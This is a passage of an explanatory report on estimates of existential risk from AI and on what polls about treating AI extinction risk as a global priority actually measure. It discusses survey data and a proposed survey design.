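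This is a milder form of the "climb to Armageddon" argument, and it depends on the same chance, s, that an accident would stop AI. The historical evidence is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, and the accident at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power although it injured nobody. But cars kill over a million people a year and no country has given them up, and no ban that followed an accident has lasted anything like a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, since preventing one saves lives directly and may barely affect the chance of a ban. In replies to critics, they add that they support making good use of accidents that occur, but not causing them.

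The four routes may not be the only ones. Dung (2025) points out in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the method exaggerates the risk if a route is left out, so its result is an upper bound. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where the aligned ones might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth route but doubt that they have missed much else.

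They also note that an overall p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do, so the risk under each strategy may be a better guide to choosing between strategies.

### Whether a more precise estimate would help

If a single probability is so little help in deciding what to do, it may not be worth making more precise. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, argues that a risk above 1% already makes AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats all seem to be below 1%. Its author doesn't think the list of worthwhile projects would change much between 1% and 99%, and asks readers to name a project they would fund at one end of the range but not the other.

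A commenter who works on prioritization had found the opposite, and would choose reliable, widely accepted estimates over billions of dollars for reducing risk. Such estimates help set budgets for different causes. They can also determine whether an action, such as racing to build AGI before a rival, is good or bad.

The author replied that how much people can change the risk matters more, and that cutting it from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the second cut would do that, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, which makes the future a tenth more valuable. But both cuts add nine percentage points of survival and so are worth the same amount, which means the error doesn't affect the author's main point.

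Another commenter thought that estimates only need to be right to the nearest factor of ten, and the author agreed. However, the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting project gave estimates for the same event that differed by a factor of 170. The commenter also asked why the other risks should all be below 1%, since the ranking depends on that too.

Both sides are right, but about different decisions. Suppose two alignment projects cost the same, and one would remove 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe while the other would remove 2%. The second is twice as good whether the risk is 1% or 99%, so a better estimate of the risk won't help a donor choose between them. A donor choosing between alignment and malaria prevention does need the estimate, because both alignment projects are worth less if the risk is low.

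The estimate matters even more when an action reduces one danger and increases another, or when it postpones a benefit, as delay does in Bostrom's model. Suppose a company could spend a year testing its system before release. Testing would remove a fifth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the delay would add two percentage points to the chance that a rival seizes power, which the company considers equally bad. Testing is then worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is above 10%, so the company needs to know whether that risk is 5% or 15%, but not whether it is 50% or 90%.

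## What the public means by calling extinction risk a priority

Donors and companies sometimes need an estimate of the risk from AI, but pollsters have often asked the public something simpler, whether they agree with a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The San Francisco non-profit released the statement in May 2023 to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

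Anyone who agrees with the sentence must think that extinction from AI is likely enough to bother with, that it would be bad, and that people can make it less likely. But they can agree without stating any of these views separately. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and cares about trillions of future lives could agree, and so could someone who puts it at 30% and cares only about people alive today. A third person might share that 30% estimate but disagree with the sentence because she thinks nothing will change the risk.

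The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", favors the first reading. And since a government can have many global priorities, people can agree with the statement without giving up any other priority.

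### Who agreed

Within days of the statement's release, the research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults. After adjusting the results to represent the adult population, it estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 voters the same question for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution about AI. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 70% agreed.

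Harvard undergraduates were less likely to agree that extinction risk from AI should be a priority. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* that about 40% of 273 students agreed. The rest didn't all disagree, since they could also choose a neutral answer. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree. Asked for their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 students wrote about job losses and nine about extinction.

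Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, though the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people saw no chance. Yet 68% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little, or not at all, about AI's negative effects. Since at least half of respondents put the chance of extinction at about 15% or more, at least 18% (50% + 68% − 100%) must have done so without worrying much. Perhaps 2100 seemed too far away to worry about, or perhaps they didn't mean the number literally.

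There is some evidence that they didn't. In April 2023 the same organization had asked about extinction using verbal options instead of percentages, and about 66% of people chose "not at all likely". The answer format is a more likely explanation for the difference than many people changing their minds in two months, because their level of worry hardly changed in that time.

### Why some people disagreed

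Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes. Some people mentioned more than one theme, and others mentioned none. The last column of the table, which matches each theme to the three questions, is this report's addition.

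| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Could be any of the three |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Probability |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Probability by a given date, and whether early work helps |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | Probability, given what people will do |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Mostly the cost of prevention |
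| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | Probability |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Probability |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Probability |

None of the themes is that human extinction would be acceptable or that people could do nothing to prevent it. Where the reasons are clear, they are mostly about probability. Koçak, Puranam and Truong found something similar among podcast guests, although a short written answer is a poor way to learn someone's views on the value of humanity's future.

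The most common reason, that other problems are higher priorities, is the hardest to classify. One person wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", which could mean that an AI disaster is less likely than nuclear war or that it would do less damage. Others said climate change was more urgent. Younger people were more likely to mention other priorities (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people). Rethink Priorities points out that some of these respondents might support action on AI and object only to the comparison with nuclear war.

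People who said that AI was not a threat yet often took this as reason enough to do nothing now. One of them mentioned that they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. This argument works only if people will also have enough time to respond once AI becomes dangerous, and if work done before then would achieve little. Both are claims about tractability, and few people stated them. People may also have thought of their reasons after forming their opinions, so answering those reasons wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

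### An audience that already agreed

If calling something a priority depends on how likely it seems, people who become more worried about extinction should also give it a higher priority. A survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 appears to test this. Nate Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees stated how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", how confident they were, and whether they agreed with the 2023 sentence.

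Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that about 180 people came to the event and 89 of them completed both surveys.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Mean risk estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
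| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose by only about six percentage points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard the arguments before.

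| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence that the discussion reassured them. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, which suggests that newcomers weren't simply catching up with people who knew more. By the end, the people who knew the least tended to give the highest estimates. They may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or may not have known the best replies.

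The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its answers are not evidence of what the public thinks. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems.

For the question about risk, attendees also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". AI Impacts didn't include this assumption when it asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023 and got a median answer of 5%. Someone who expects governments to step in might answer 60% with the assumption and 20% without it. A second question about the risk if governments do intervene would have shown how much attendees thought intervention could reduce the risk.

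The results can't show whether people give the risk higher priority when they think it is more likely, because all but about six of the 89 people agreed with the sentence from the start. About 65 had already chosen "strongly agree", so their answers on priority could not rise however much more worried they became. At least 36% of attendees (93% + 43% − 100%) must have agreed before the event while putting the risk below 40%, so a probability much lower than the audience's average was enough for them.

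Kestin and Soares found that people whose risk estimates rose also tended to become more confident, but they don't report whether these people also came to agree more strongly that extinction risk is a priority. Even if strong agreement had risen most in this group, the talk might also have changed their views about how bad or how preventable extinction would be.

### Whether priority follows probability

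Better evidence comes from a set of studies about human extinction from any cause. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked separately how likely extinction was, how bad it would be, whether people could prevent it and how high a priority it should be.

In one sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. So even when most people agree that something is the highest priority, they may rank other issues above it when they have to choose.

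This wasn't because they thought prevention was hopeless. In the first sample, 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But someone could agree with that while thinking that a trillion dollars would barely make a difference.

The median American in that sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% before prevention became the top priority. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15% and 40%. Expected value alone can't explain such high thresholds. If extinction is at least eight thousand times as bad as the death of a million people, someone who set priorities by expected value and had a 30% threshold for extinction wouldn't make even the certain loss of a city of a million their top priority.

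Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the threshold. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This group then gave a median threshold of 9.5% for human extinction, compared with 20% for the other half. But they were no more willing to prioritize preventing extinction over issues such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 (strongly favor the other issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction), the averages were 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

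In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% for people without the training. Yet the two groups gave extinction almost the same average priority, at −0.69 and −0.68.

People may decide on their priorities first and not revise them when their forecasts change. Or the training may have taught people to write down smaller numbers without making them feel safer. The untrained groups in the two experiments differed by more than a point on the same scale, far more than either lesson changed the answers, so the sample or the wording may matter a great deal.

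### How bad people think extinction would be

In the American sample that ranked the eight issues, 66% said that human extinction within 100 years would be bad, 7% said it would be good and 27% said neither. Even those who called it bad did not thereby say how bad it would be compared with other disasters.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

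- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most participants ranked no catastrophe best, 80% of people dying second and everyone dying worst. They could still disagree about whether the first gap, between no catastrophe and 80% dying, is bigger than the second, between 80% and 100%. With eight billion people alive, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks the second gap is bigger must care about something besides the number of deaths, such as the loss of every future generation. The researchers describe people who hold this view as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

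They also tried versions in which the victims were zebras, or people became sterile instead of dying. In another version, they reminded participants that survivors could recover and have a long future. In a final version, the survivors' descendants would live in a utopia. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

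| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences, and that they might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more. The results for zebras and for the reminder fit this explanation. But a reminder about the future draws attention to only one side of the comparison. A description of the 6.4 billion people who die in the first gap might have shifted the answers the other way.

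The last column covers only 65 people, whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk. Their answers suggest that the view motivates people to work on preventing extinction, though people could also adopt it from colleagues after they start.

This difference in values is much larger than agreement with the 2023 sentence suggests. Suppose one project cuts the chance of extinction from AI by one percentage point, and another makes the same cut to the chance of a pandemic that would kill 80% of humanity. Someone who counts only deaths should think the AI project is worth 1.25 times as much. If the future could hold a trillion lives, and humanity would recover fully from the pandemic, someone who counts those lives equally should think the AI project is worth more than 150 times as much. Both could agree that AI belongs alongside pandemics,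 but the second person would think this greatly understates the importance of preventing extinction from AI.

In these experiments, nothing replaces humanity after extinction. The utopia version even specifies that extinction destroys all human knowledge and culture, which an AI successor might preserve. The answers therefore don't show whether the public would consider replacement by AI better or worse than extinction with no successor. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence would be bad, but as a philosophical question. Pollsters could test public opinion by adding a fourth outcome to Parfit's three, in which every human dies and conscious AI systems carry on.

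### What "concerned" measures in 2026

More recent American polls mostly ask about concern. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and finds that negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all of them. In a Pew Research Center poll, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The comparison also includes a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

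A person's concern about extinction can depend on both how likely they think it is and how bad they think it would be. One parent might be very concerned because she thinks extinction is 50% likely. Another might put it at 1% and be just as concerned, because he can't bear even a small chance of losing his children. Evidence that the risk was only 1% would reassure the first parent but not the second, who already believed that. A third person might expect extinction but say he isn't concerned, because he feels powerless and has stopped thinking about it.

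The headline figures also shouldn't be read as a trend. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 76% believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The slightly lower Quinnipiac figure, 73%, measures concern, and people can believe that something *could* happen without being concerned about it.

Other questions don't mention extinction. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Someone might say so because they worry about jobs, deepfakes or human extinction. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the 2023 poll, similar shares of Democrats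 (75%) and Republicans (78%) said that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The parties may have moved apart since then, or they may still agree about what is possible but differ over how likely it is or which other risks they have in mind.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object that prioritizing extinction risk draws attention and money away from harm that AI already causes, such as misinformation, invasions of privacy and biased decisions. They can hold this view and still accept that extinction is possible and would be terrible.

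Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from articles and interviews. The critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, the researchers ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would crowd out work on present harms.

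The researchers find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the critics would predict. Interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady while talk of extinction has increased. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in AI development, but readers can check these examples.

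Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks.

Money and staff are more limited than public concern. If a regulator with 20 employees moves five of them from investigating biased hiring software to studying loss of control, the investigations will probably suffer. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some such trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. Whether the regulator should move the five people depends on how much they would reduce the risk and how bad extinction would be, compared with the good they do now. The critics could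 be right about that regulator even if they are wrong about public attention.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) complains instead that talk of extinction has achieved too little. It calls the 2023 statement the most successful attempt to get public and media attention, but sees no strong evidence that such warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI. It suggests that campaigners may do better by talking about more concrete harms. This argument is about the tractability of one way of campaigning. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% could accept it and choose to campaign on other harms.

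### Questions that would keep the three apart

A short survey could find out what people mean when they call extinction from AI a priority. Some of its questions would be adapted from ones that Coleman et al. and Schubert et al. have used.

| Question for respondents | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1. If governments do no more about AI than they do today, how likely is AI to cause the death of every human by 2100? | Probability of extinction |
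| 2. On the same assumption, how likely is it that people will survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI by 2100? | Probability of disempowerment |
| 3. Which is the bigger difference: between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people, or between that and one that kills everyone? | Badness of extinction |
| 4. If every human died, would it be better, worse or no different if conscious AI systems carried on? | Badness of succession |
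| 5. If governments spent ten times as much on preventing these outcomes, what would your answers to questions 1 and 2 be? | Tractability |
| 6. How would you divide an extra $100 of public money between preventing extinction from AI, reducing the harm AI does now, preventing pandemics, preventing nuclear war and improving healthcare? | Priority |

A person who answers 10% to the first question and 9% when the fifth question repeats it thinks the extra spending would reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. Someone who answers 10% both times thinks it would not reduce the risk at all, a belief that responses to the 2023 sentence could not show. The last question avoids the ceiling that Kestin and Soares encountered, because respondents can give more to one cause only by giving less to another.

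Pollsters should ask half the respondents the last question first, in case thinking about probabilities changes how people divide the money. They should also let some people answer in odds, since the public has given far lower estimates of extinction risk in that format.

Researchers could then test whether people's priorities depend on how likely they think extinction is by giving a random half of the respondents new evidence about its likelihood only. If that half put the chance of extinction at 2% and the other half put it at 20%, but both still gave AI $15 of the $100, their priorities would depend on something other than their forecasts.
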